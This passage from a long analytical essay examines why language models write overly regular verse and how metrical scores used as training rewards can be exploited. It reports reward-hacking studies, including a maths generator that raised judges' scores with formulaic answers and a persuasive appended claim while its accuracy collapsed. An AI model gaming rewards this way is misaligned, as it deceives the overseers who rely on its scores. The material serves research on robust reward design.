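Glaser found a similar excess of regularity in stress. Runs of three unstressed syllables appear in 41 per cent of the eighteenth-century pentameter lines but only 5 per cent of the lines of blank verse by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the human line "What fully to describe is past my Art", for example, *-ly to de-* is such a run, and *to* falls in position 4, a strong position. Any such run leaves at least one strong position unstressed, so a reward that subtracted a point for each unstressed syllable in a strong position would eliminate these runs.

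About 30 per cent of the eighteenth-century lines contain a stressed syllable followed by two unstressed ones and another stressed one, usually because the first foot is inverted. When Glaser asked GPT-4o for this kind of rhythmic variation, the pattern became rarer in its verse.

Marina Tarlinskaja's hand counts, which Glaser reproduces, show how often human poets stress each strong position. The last column is the sum of the five percentages, which equals the average number of stressed strong positions in a line.

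| | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average per line, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | 78% | 98% | 74% | 86% | 99% | 4.35 |
| Byron | 71% | 80% | 76% | 70% | 94% | 3.91 |
| Frost | 61% | 79% | 75% | 74% | 94% | 3.83 |
| Shakespeare | 61% | 82% | 73% | 69% | 93% | 3.78 |
| Donne | 61% | 80% | 67% | 71% | 78% | 3.57 |
| Ten-syllable stretches of prose | 38% | 40% | 48% | 38% | 80% | 2.44 |

Four of the five poets leave more than a fifth of strong positions unstressed. Glaser reports that GPT-4o's lines were far more regular than any of the poets', especially in the first two positions, despite prompts for variations such as inversion.

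Comparisons with Tarlinskaja's figures are approximate, because a person and a program will sometimes mark stress differently. The figures of 41 and 5 per cent are safer to compare, since Prosodic scanned both sets of lines. The eighteenth century is also a demanding comparison, because it was the century of Pope, the most regular poet in the table. The main weakness is that Glaser does not say how many lines GPT-4o wrote.

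Glaser also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost* and compared it with the ordinary version, which was only instructed to write as Milton. In the printed samples, the ordinary version ends every line with a pause and repeatedly divides lines after the fourth syllable. The fine-tuned version runs sentences over the line endings and varies where it pauses, while keeping to ten syllables a line. With only one sample from each version, the comparison illustrates the difference more than it measures it, but it suggests that a modest amount of fine-tuning can change the rigid style.

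Glaser's explanation is that language models lack information about sound and build lines out of stock poetic phrases. As evidence, Glaser gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a worked example and had it scan Shakespeare's Sonnet 129. It marked five of the fourteen lines as starting on a strong position and scanned two of them as trochaic throughout, including "Mad in pursuit and in possession so". This is poor scansion, but scanning and writing verse are different skills. A model that alternates stresses almost perfectly in its own verse must have learned a good deal about word stress in some form.

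### Readers with and without training

Regular verse may appeal to the kind of people whose approval developers collect. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used the first five short poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary Dorothea Lasky. They asked 1,634 people, few of whom read much poetry, to guess whether each poem was by a person or a machine. The guesses were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

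Another 696 people rated ten of the poems on seven-point scales. The machine poems scored about one point higher than the human ones for overall quality. The largest gap was for rhythm, at 1.17 points, and originality was the only one of 14 qualities on which the machine poems had no clear advantage. If developers tuned models on the approval of readers like these, the models would learn to write regular rhythms even though nobody had chosen regularity as a goal.

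In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the word "indistinguishable". He examined the form of 49 of the machine poems, leaving out one that just copied Chaucer. All but two alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consist entirely of four-line stanzas. He proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88 per cent of both the machine and the human poems in the experiment.

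Davis devised the rule after reading these poems, so 88 per cent probably overstates its accuracy. The rule was also right for 85 per cent of the 702 poems in an anthology, but people wrote all of them, so this only tests how often the rule mistakes a human poem for a machine's.

Davis also lists lines that make little sense, and in several the rhyme seems to be the cause. One poem has "felt the world amass" to rhyme with "grass", and another has "no reward or glass" to rhyme with "farce". These rhyme words resemble the ones that Zugarini and colleagues' system added to complete its rhymes, although ChatGPT is not known to have been trained with a reward for rhyme.

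Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that readers preferred the machine poems because they are easier to understand. Davis adds that preferring easier poems can be reasonable, and that poets such as Longfellow or Housman might have done better than the difficult ones in the experiment. The result may therefore depend as much on the choice of human poems as on ChatGPT.

Liking a poem also affects guesses about who wrote it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Beauty Is Human*, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 people who rated the poems without being told anything about the author. Each extra point a reader gave a poem went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance that they would call it human, whoever had written it. A developer who rewarded verse for passing as human would therefore partly be rewarding it for being liked.

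Trained readers may have different preferences from general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the judgements of 28 readers trained in creative writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers, using prose texts. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing, while the general readers preferred the machine's writing for quality in 50 to 62 per cent of trials, depending on the model. The trained readers agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed (0.08). Readers liked the models' writing better after the models were trained on books, which fits Glaser's experiment with Milton.

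### Form scores and judged creativity

*POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026) compared 30 models with human poets in seven fixed forms, mostly ballads and sonnets. Each model received 203 prompts, each giving the form, metre, rhyme and theme of a human poem. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the poems from 1 to 5 without seeing the authors' names, and seven experts, including poets and literary scholars, graded a sample of 58.

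| Writer | Form, Gemini's grade | Creativity, Gemini's grade | Quality, Gemini's grade | Quality, experts' grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.26 | 2.90 | 3.11 | 2.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.74 | 2.84 | 2.93 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 2.91 | 2.97 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.41 | 2.91 | 2.90 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.62 | 2.95 | 2.75 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.29 | 2.15 | 1.92 | – |
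| Human poets | – | 4.02 | 4.22 | 3.46 |

A developer who chose between good models by their form scores would not reliably get the more creative one. DeepSeek-R1 was fifth for form, but Gemini ranked it first among the models for creativity and quality. The experts also ranked it first for quality, though they rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly higher for creativity. Across the seven models, the correlation between form and creativity is 0.45, but it falls to −0.41 without Llama, which came last for both. With so few models, neither figure establishes a trend.

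Some of Gemini's preference for human poems may come from familiarity, since it recognised 80 of the 203. The experts recognised only one of the 13 human poems they graded, but still scored human poets more than a point above every model. The experts agreed modestly with Gemini, with a kappa of 0.36 when larger disagreements count more heavily.

The human poems are also unusually regular. Li and colleagues started with 1,309 poems from two online collections and kept the 203 in which their program detected a standard pattern of metre and rhyme. It isn't clear how many of the other poems were irregular and how many the program misread. Either way, a similar program used as a reward could reject much published verse. Li and colleagues' program gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems only 0.50 out of 1 for form, even though Gemini and the experts both graded them the most accurate of any model's.

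When a prompt asked for a ballad rhyming ABCB, some weaker models defaulted to the more common ABAB. A metre checker that ignored rhyme would miss this error, and many readers might prefer the extra rhyme.

### The age of the models

Most of these measurements describe older models. The closest to a recent measurement is in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), which includes poems by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and treats regular line length as one of the features that distinguish machine poems from human ones. However, line length in Korean is only loosely comparable to stress in English.

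| Source | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT 3.5 | 2022 |
| Heuser | ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, three Claude models, DeepSeek, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 | 2022 to about early 2025 |
| Glaser, generated verse | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 |
| Glaser, scansion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 |
| Li and colleagues | 30 models, the newest from the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to early 2025 |
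| Korean poetry study | Several, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | up to late 2025 |

Holyoak (2026), a poet and psychologist, compared the writing of one short poem with the operation of GPT-5, but one poem isn't enough to establish a habit. Nobody appears to have published stress counts for English verse by any model released in 2026. Newer models may be more flexible, or may vary their metre when asked.

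### Possible causes of the regularity

A generator that maximised a metre score would produce almost no metrical violations. GPT-4o's blank verse comes much closer to this than human verse does, but anything like a metre score need not be the cause. Lau and colleagues' plain language model learned a regular metre just by imitating sonnets, with no tuning on approval.

Approval could also have produced the regularity in more than one way. Raters may have liked a steady rhythm, as Porter and Machery's readers did. Rettberg's reading group suspected that hurried, badly paid workers gave high marks to whatever looked most like a poem. Some of the approval may have come from other language models, as Heilig suspects it did for GPT-5's fiction.

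Tuning might also increase regularity even when the raters don't care about metre. It often narrows a model's output towards the most probable text, which in iambic pentameter means regular lines. The Korean study mentions a similar loss of diversity as a possible reason for repetitive sentence endings, but says it has not established the cause.

Glaser argues that models reproduce whichever forms are common online, so they can write a haiku of 5, 7 and 5 syllables but not reliably a variant of 6, 8 and 6. Glaser also found that asking for variation made the verse stiffer, so a prompt that mentions metre may itself have that effect. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment with readers of Czech poems, cites a 2024 comparison of several types of earlier English generator that found too little rhyme rather than too much.

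Researchers could separate some of these causes with an open model such as OLMo 2, whose developer has released versions from successive stages of training. They could have each version continue the same unrhymed pentameter openings, then count the unstressed strong positions. A sharp change in the count after the model learned from example answers would point to imitation, and one after preference training would point to approval or to a general loss of variety. To tell these last two apart, researchers could show raters pairs of lines with the same meaning but different rhythms and see whether they prefer the more regular line.

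## Whether combining competing scores reduces exploitation

Different metrical rules often accept different bad lines. The rewritten "Pluck" line passes the stress maximum rule but fails Kiparsky's, so a generator rewarded by both rules gets a lower reward for it than for a line that passes both. An ensemble combines several scores into one reward so that one scorer may catch what another misses. Its weakness is shared error, where all the scorers misjudge the same outputs in the same way.

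### Ways of combining scores

| Method | Reward | Bad lines that still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score | Lines that several scorers overrate, or that one overrates heavily |
| Minimum | The lowest score | Lines that every scorer overrates |
| All must pass | 1 if every score reaches its pass mark, otherwise 0 | Lines that every scorer wrongly passes |
| Penalty for disagreement | The average score minus a multiple of the spread | Lines that every scorer overrates by a similar amount |
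| Held-out check | The training scorers' verdict, while the developer monitors another scorer that has no influence on training | Lines that the held-out scorer overrates too |
| Separate targets | The score from one school of metrics, which the prompt names | Lines that this school's scorer overrates |

Scores need a common scale before a program can average them or take the lowest. A maxent penalty can exceed 20, while a yes/no rule gives only 0 or 1, so a plain average of the two would mostly reflect the penalty.

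Using separate targets means treating the scorers as descriptions of different kinds of verse, each worth writing, whereas taking a mean or a minimum means treating them as imperfect measurements of one quality.

### How much averaging can remove

Suppose that a line has a true quality $q$ and that two scorers rate it $q + e_1$ and $q + e_2$. Their errors average zero over many lines, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average score is $(e_1 + e_2)/2$, and its variance is

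$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

If the scorers' errors are independent, averaging in a second scorer halves the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it removes only a tenth. With $J$ scorers, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$. This approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as $J$ grows, so at a correlation of 0.8, at least 80 per cent of the variance remains however many scorers are added.

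An optimizer looks for the lines with the largest errors, so the variance alone does not measure the damage. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how far the winner's score can exceed its true quality when a program picks the best of $K$ candidates. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected excess is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the average's error. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the limits are:

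| Scorers | Variance | 32 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Two, correlation 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.50 | 4.07 |
| Two, independent | 0.5 | 1.86 | 3.03 |

Searching more candidates cancels the benefit of adding scorers. With two independent scorers, the limit at $32^2 = 1{,}024$ candidates is the same as with one scorer at 32, and a training run usually scores far more than 1,024 outputs. The formula also assumes the errors keep the same distribution as the search goes on. A generator that learns to produce outputs the scorers misjudge breaks this assumption, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover such training.

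*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for training with a KL penalty. It considers a generator trained on the average of $n$ scorers drawn independently from one population, such as repeated training runs of the same reward model. As $n$ grows, the generator's true reward approaches that of a generator trained on the population's average score. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many scorers. In the limit, the generator is ideal if the population's average score is correct, but adding scorers does not remove a bias in that average.

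The proof assumes that scores have fixed limits and that training finds the exact optimum. It gives a rate of improvement but no useful estimate of how large the improvement is. For scores between −1 and 1, one constant in the worst-case bound is about 7 when the penalty on drift has a weight of 1, and about $10^{23}$ at the weight of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used. Real gaps will be much smaller than this suggests, but a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many scorers are enough.

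The errors of different metrical theories are also likely to be correlated, because the theories aren't independent of one another. Many of the candidate constraints for the maxent grammar came from Kiparsky's work, and programs for rival theories would probably use the same pronouncing dictionary.

Disagreement between scorers can be a misleading warning sign. In the two-scorer example, the correlated pair is easier to exploit than the independent pair, but its scores disagree less. The average squared distance of the scores from their mean is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/2$, which is 0.1 for the correlated pair and 0.5 for the independent pair.

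Afrin and Shihab also proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error, because adding any amount $h$ to a line's true quality and subtracting $h$ from every scorer's error leaves all the scores the same. If three rules give a line full marks, the line may be excellent or the rules may all be wrong, and only evidence from outside the ensemble can show which.

### Four lines and three metrical rules

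Both "Pluck" lines and the repeated cups can show what an ensemble of metrical rules would do. In a fourth line, "The judges record seven final votes", *record* is a verb, with its stress on the second syllable. If all three programs use a dictionary lookup that returns the noun, *RECord*, they find a perfect alternation of weak and strong syllables, although a reader would hear a stress in weak position 5.

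The stress maximum rule and Kiparsky's rule give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. To put the maxent penalty on the same scale, the example uses $1 - \text{penalty}/24$, since the highest penalty in the *Sonnets* is just under 24. The pass mark is a penalty of 12. The penalty for the fourth line is an estimate from the published weights, assuming one phrase break after *judges*.

| Line | Stress maximum | Kiparsky | Maxent (penalty) | Mean | Minimum | All must pass |
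|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluck the keen teeth from the fierce tiger's jaws | 1 | 1 | 0.55 (10.83) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Pluck immense teeth from enraged tigers' jaws | 1 | 0 | 0.33 (16.01) | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| The cup the cup the cup the cup the cup | 1 | 1 | 0.97 (0.76) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 |
| The judges record seven final votes | 1 | 1 | 0.98 (0.60) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |

All three combinations rank the rewrite last, which fixes the "Pluck" exploit. Kiparsky's rule alone would also have done this, but a developer who combines the rules does not need to know in advance which one has the loophole.

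The line of repeated cups still beats Shakespeare's line under the mean and the minimum of the three scores, and ties with it when all three must pass. Penalising disagreement increases the cups' advantage, because the three scores differ less for the cups than for Shakespeare. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean widens the cups' lead from 0.14 to 0.34.

Another metrical rule is unlikely to help, because any rule that rejected this pattern would also reject lines by real poets. Kiparsky illustrates a perfect match between stress and metre with "Of hand, of foot, of lip, of eye, of brow", from Sonnet 106. Like the cups line, it pairs a function word with a stressed noun five times. If each comma counts as a major break, the maxent penalty for Shakespeare's line is about 4.2, which is higher than the penalty for the cups line.

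A scorer for meaning could give the cups a low score, but its effect depends on how the program combines that score with the others. If the scorer gives the cups 0 and the program averages this with the other three scores, the cups still get 0.74, because those three measure nearly the same thing. If a line must pass the meaning test before it can score above 0, the cups get 0. The judge that applies the test may have its own weaknesses, such as the preference for ornate nonsense that Heilig found in OpenAI's models.

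The line about the judges would also pass a test for meaning. With the correct stress, it would fail Kiparsky's rule, its maxent penalty would rise to about 6.4, and its mean score would fall from 0.99 to 0.58. It would still pass the stress maximum rule, because *-cord* stands next to another stressed syllable. The wrong stress comes from the dictionary that the rules share, so adding more rules that use it cannot correct the error.

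Hayes and colleagues checked stress without relying on a dictionary. They inferred how Milton stressed the verb *triumph* from where he places it in the line, and tested their own stress marks the same way. The ten most frequent words they normally marked as unstressed fell in weak positions 76.2 per cent of the time, and the ten most frequent stressed words fell in strong positions 76.0 per cent of the time. A developer could run the same check on every word in the dictionary and review the mismatches. The check works only for words that poets use often, and people must have written the verse, since a generator's own lines would repeat the dictionary's mistakes.

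### Experiments with panels of learned judges

The early experiments on ensembles used reward models for general text. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum and penalising disagreement. Their tasks had no true answers, so they used another reward model, the "gold" model, to judge quality. For best-of-*n* sampling, they generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

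Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were noisy, selecting by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold score, but selecting by the minimum or with the disagreement penalty did not. Under reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced the decline in gold score but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. The main limitation, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, is that any bias the ensemble shared with the gold model would count as quality.

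*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models built from separately pretrained language models with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than single models, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. Some exploits still worked against every member, because all the reward models made similar errors. For metre, this suggests that changing the weights of one grammar would add less protection than using a scorer with a different source of information.

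Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a program can check the answers. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 320 grade-school problems, then had five judges choose among them. The results below come from 120 problems they kept for the final test.

| Method of choosing | Problems with a correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean of five judges | 10.0% |
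| Minimum, or mean with a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

The mean of five judges' scores chose correctly on 2.8 per cent more of the problems than an average single judge did, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The differences between the methods of combining scores were too small to distinguish from chance. Even the best method missed most of the available correct solutions. Only 3 per cent of the solutions were correct, so the test was unusually hard, and the results may not hold for stronger generators.

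In a separate test with reward models from several families, a panel of four was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited panel would be worth about 1.8. The panel may be worth more than these figures suggest, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned model, and random noise in that model looks like an error shared by all the judges.

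The same problem weakens the held-out check. Afrin and Shihab compared scores from two held-out models of different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended writing, a developer's choice of held-out model could therefore determine whether training appeared to be going well.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested an ensemble over a long training run. A four-billion-parameter model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a judge then received the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

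Accuracy rose from roughly 30 per cent to more than 90 with the model judging its own work. When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the generator itself and fixed copies of three models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again improved and then fell while the reward kept rising. The generator had found templates that most of the judges rated highly.

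Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities already gives extra weight to a judge who dissents with a low score. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. The failure is therefore hard to explain as a majority outvoting one sound judge. Using only the lowest score might have resisted exploitation for longer, but this was not tested.

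Showing the judge a few of the true answers helped much more than adding judges. When the judge saw the answers to 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 per cent accuracy declined only slightly. Verse has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent would be to have experts grade a small random sample of the generator's lines throughout training. One per cent may not be enough when the experts disagree.

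### Exploits that the sum creates

Combining scores can also cause reward hacking even when each score is sound. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics using the equally weighted sum of three rewards, each from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

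The model had learned to give short, tidy, wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of 3 and are much easier to produce than correct solutions. Comparing answers within a group can then penalise the rare correct solution. Suppose that seven of eight answers are wrong but tidy, with 2 points each, and the eighth is correct but long and badly formatted, with 1 point. After normalisation, the wrong answers score +0.38 each and the correct one −2.65, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

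Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to change the weights during training, giving more weight to a reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving, and less to one that is already high and steady. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks for a Qwen model with four billion parameters.

| Training | Correct answers | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
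| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

A developer who looked only at the average would choose the model with the fewest correct answers. The damage isn't inevitable. A DeepSeek model went from 8.5 per cent correct to 15.9 per cent with equal weights and 18.6 per cent with changing weights. Yuan and colleagues also report that changing weights improved results on questions that need citations and on open-ended requests, but they measured those gains with automatic evaluators or reward models instead of true answers.

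Poetry rewards often let high scores on some qualities offset low scores on others. The Japanese rap couplet that repeated *toku* could score well because its format, length and rhyme made up for a failure that the reward barely measured. If a developer adds scores for metre, rhyme and meaning with equal weights, the generator will probably improve metre and rhyme first because they are easier to raise. Requiring a line to make sense before it earns points for form stops the generator from trading meaning for metre and rhyme. But if almost no early lines pass, the generator gets little guidance, so the developer may have to start with a model that already writes coherent lines.

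Yuan and colleagues' method treats a low score as neglected and gives it more weight. This could cause trouble if the scores represent rival schools. When two schools have incompatible standards, one score may be low because the other is high, and no weighting will satisfy both.

### When the experts really disagree

Averaging scores to reduce measurement error assumes that each line has one true quality. If experts disagree because they want different things, averaging removes something of value. A reward that requires a line to pass both Shakespeare's and Milton's rules rejects Milton's line ending in *future* and Shakespeare's line with *strong youth*. Averaging the two verdicts gives each of these lines 0.5 and gives 1 to a plainer line that both sets of rules accept. Either way, training favours verse without the metrical licences that distinguish the two poets.

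A mean of graded scores can also favour a compromise that neither school wants. Suppose two schools score three lines out of 10. The first line gets 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 6 from both. The mean selects the third line, although each school clearly prefers one of the other two.

The effect on a whole generator follows from a formula that Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, used to predict the results of training. If each school has its own ideal generator, trained from the same starting model with the same KL penalty, the ideal generator for a weighted average of their rewards is a weighted product:

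$$\pi_{\text{average}}(y) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y)^{\alpha_k}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1.$$

Here $\pi_k(y)$ is the probability that school $k$'s generator writes text $y$, and $\alpha_k$ is that school's weight. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a text that one school's generator almost never writes becomes rare in the combination. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented, and the third column is calculated from them with equal weights.

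| Kind of line | Shakespeare generator | Milton generator | Trained on the average reward | Half the poems from each generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a licence only Shakespeare allows | 64% | 4% | 25% | 34% |
| Uses a licence only Milton allows | 4% | 64% | 25% | 34% |
| Acceptable to both | 32% | 32% | 50% | 32% |

Averaging the two schools' scores raises the share of lines acceptable to both schools from 32 to 50 per cent, which is higher than in either school's own verse. Alternating between the two generators leaves the share at 32 per cent.

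Hamidieh and colleagues tested the formula with 20 programmatic rewards for features of text such as formality, readability and variety of vocabulary. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each reward. For each of 32 mixtures of 2 to 16 rewards, they predicted the outcome by combining the single-reward models and trained a new model on the mixture. They compared the prediction with the newly trained model because these rewards have no true answers.

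Given the weights of the mixture, the prediction typically missed the trained model's gain in reward by 19 per cent, while two training runs with different random seeds typically differed by 12 per cent. In all 32 cases, the prediction was closer to the trained model's behaviour than the starting model was. For models trained on fixed pairs of responses instead of their own new output, predictions of reward were about as accurate, but only 13 of 32 predictions were closer to the trained model's behaviour than the starting model was.

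The predictions also needed an adjustment because the changes learned by the separate models partly cancelled out when combined, which otherwise left the predicted models too close to the starting model, especially in mixtures of many rewards. A developer could use the method to preview how bland a mixture of metrical schools would be before paying for training. It is less suitable for finding exploits, since Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether it predicts unintended effects such as rare failures.

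The maxent grammars allow a rough estimate for run-on lines, which end without a major break and make up 14 per cent of Shakespeare's lines and 56 per cent of Milton's. If a generator exactly matched the average of the two grammars, and run-on lines were independent of other features, the odds of a run-on line would be the geometric mean of the two poets' odds:

$$\sqrt{\frac{302}{1839} \times \frac{1279}{1014}} \approx 0.46,$$

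which is a rate of about 31 per cent. Neither poet wrote this way, but a reader might like the result perfectly well. A style that no school defends isn't necessarily a bad one. A generator that simply maximized the averaged score would avoid run-on lines altogether, because both grammars penalise them.

The criticism that combined scores favour bland verse applies mainly to taking the mean or minimum of graded scores, which keeps rewarding smoother lines. Requiring a line to pass every rule gives Shakespeare's rough "Pluck" line the same reward as the smoothest lines. This requirement excludes some good verse but does not favour the dullest of the lines that pass.

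A majority vote would reject fewer lines than requiring every rule to pass them. Suppose that three rules each pass 10 per cent of bad lines and reject 10 per cent of good ones, all independently. If all three must pass a line, 0.1 per cent of bad lines and 73 per cent of good ones get through. If two are enough, the figures are 2.8 per cent and 97.2 per cent. The vote looks better on this calculation, but an optimizer can learn to produce mostly bad lines from that 2.8 per cent. Requiring unanimity is therefore safer against exploitation, though it rejects more unusual lines.

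Keeping the schools' targets separate avoids the compromise. The prompt names a school, and only that school's rule is used to score the metre. Qu and colleagues' score for *ci* poems treated the variants of a tune similarly. The chosen rule should apply to the whole poem. If each line could pass under any school's rule, a generator could write a poem that follows Milton in one line and Shakespeare in the next, but neither throughout.

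However, this brings back each school's loopholes. A generator asked for verse that satisfies the stress maximum rule could again write lines like the "Pluck" rewrite, since Kiparsky's rule would no longer exclude them. A reasonable compromise is to make every poem pass tests that all the schools would accept, such as making sense and not repeating itself, and to judge the metre by one school's rules. All the schools would also want correct pronunciations, though these would differ for older poets.

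Separate targets also need scores that can tell the schools apart, which the Milton grammar barely does for Milton and Shakespeare.
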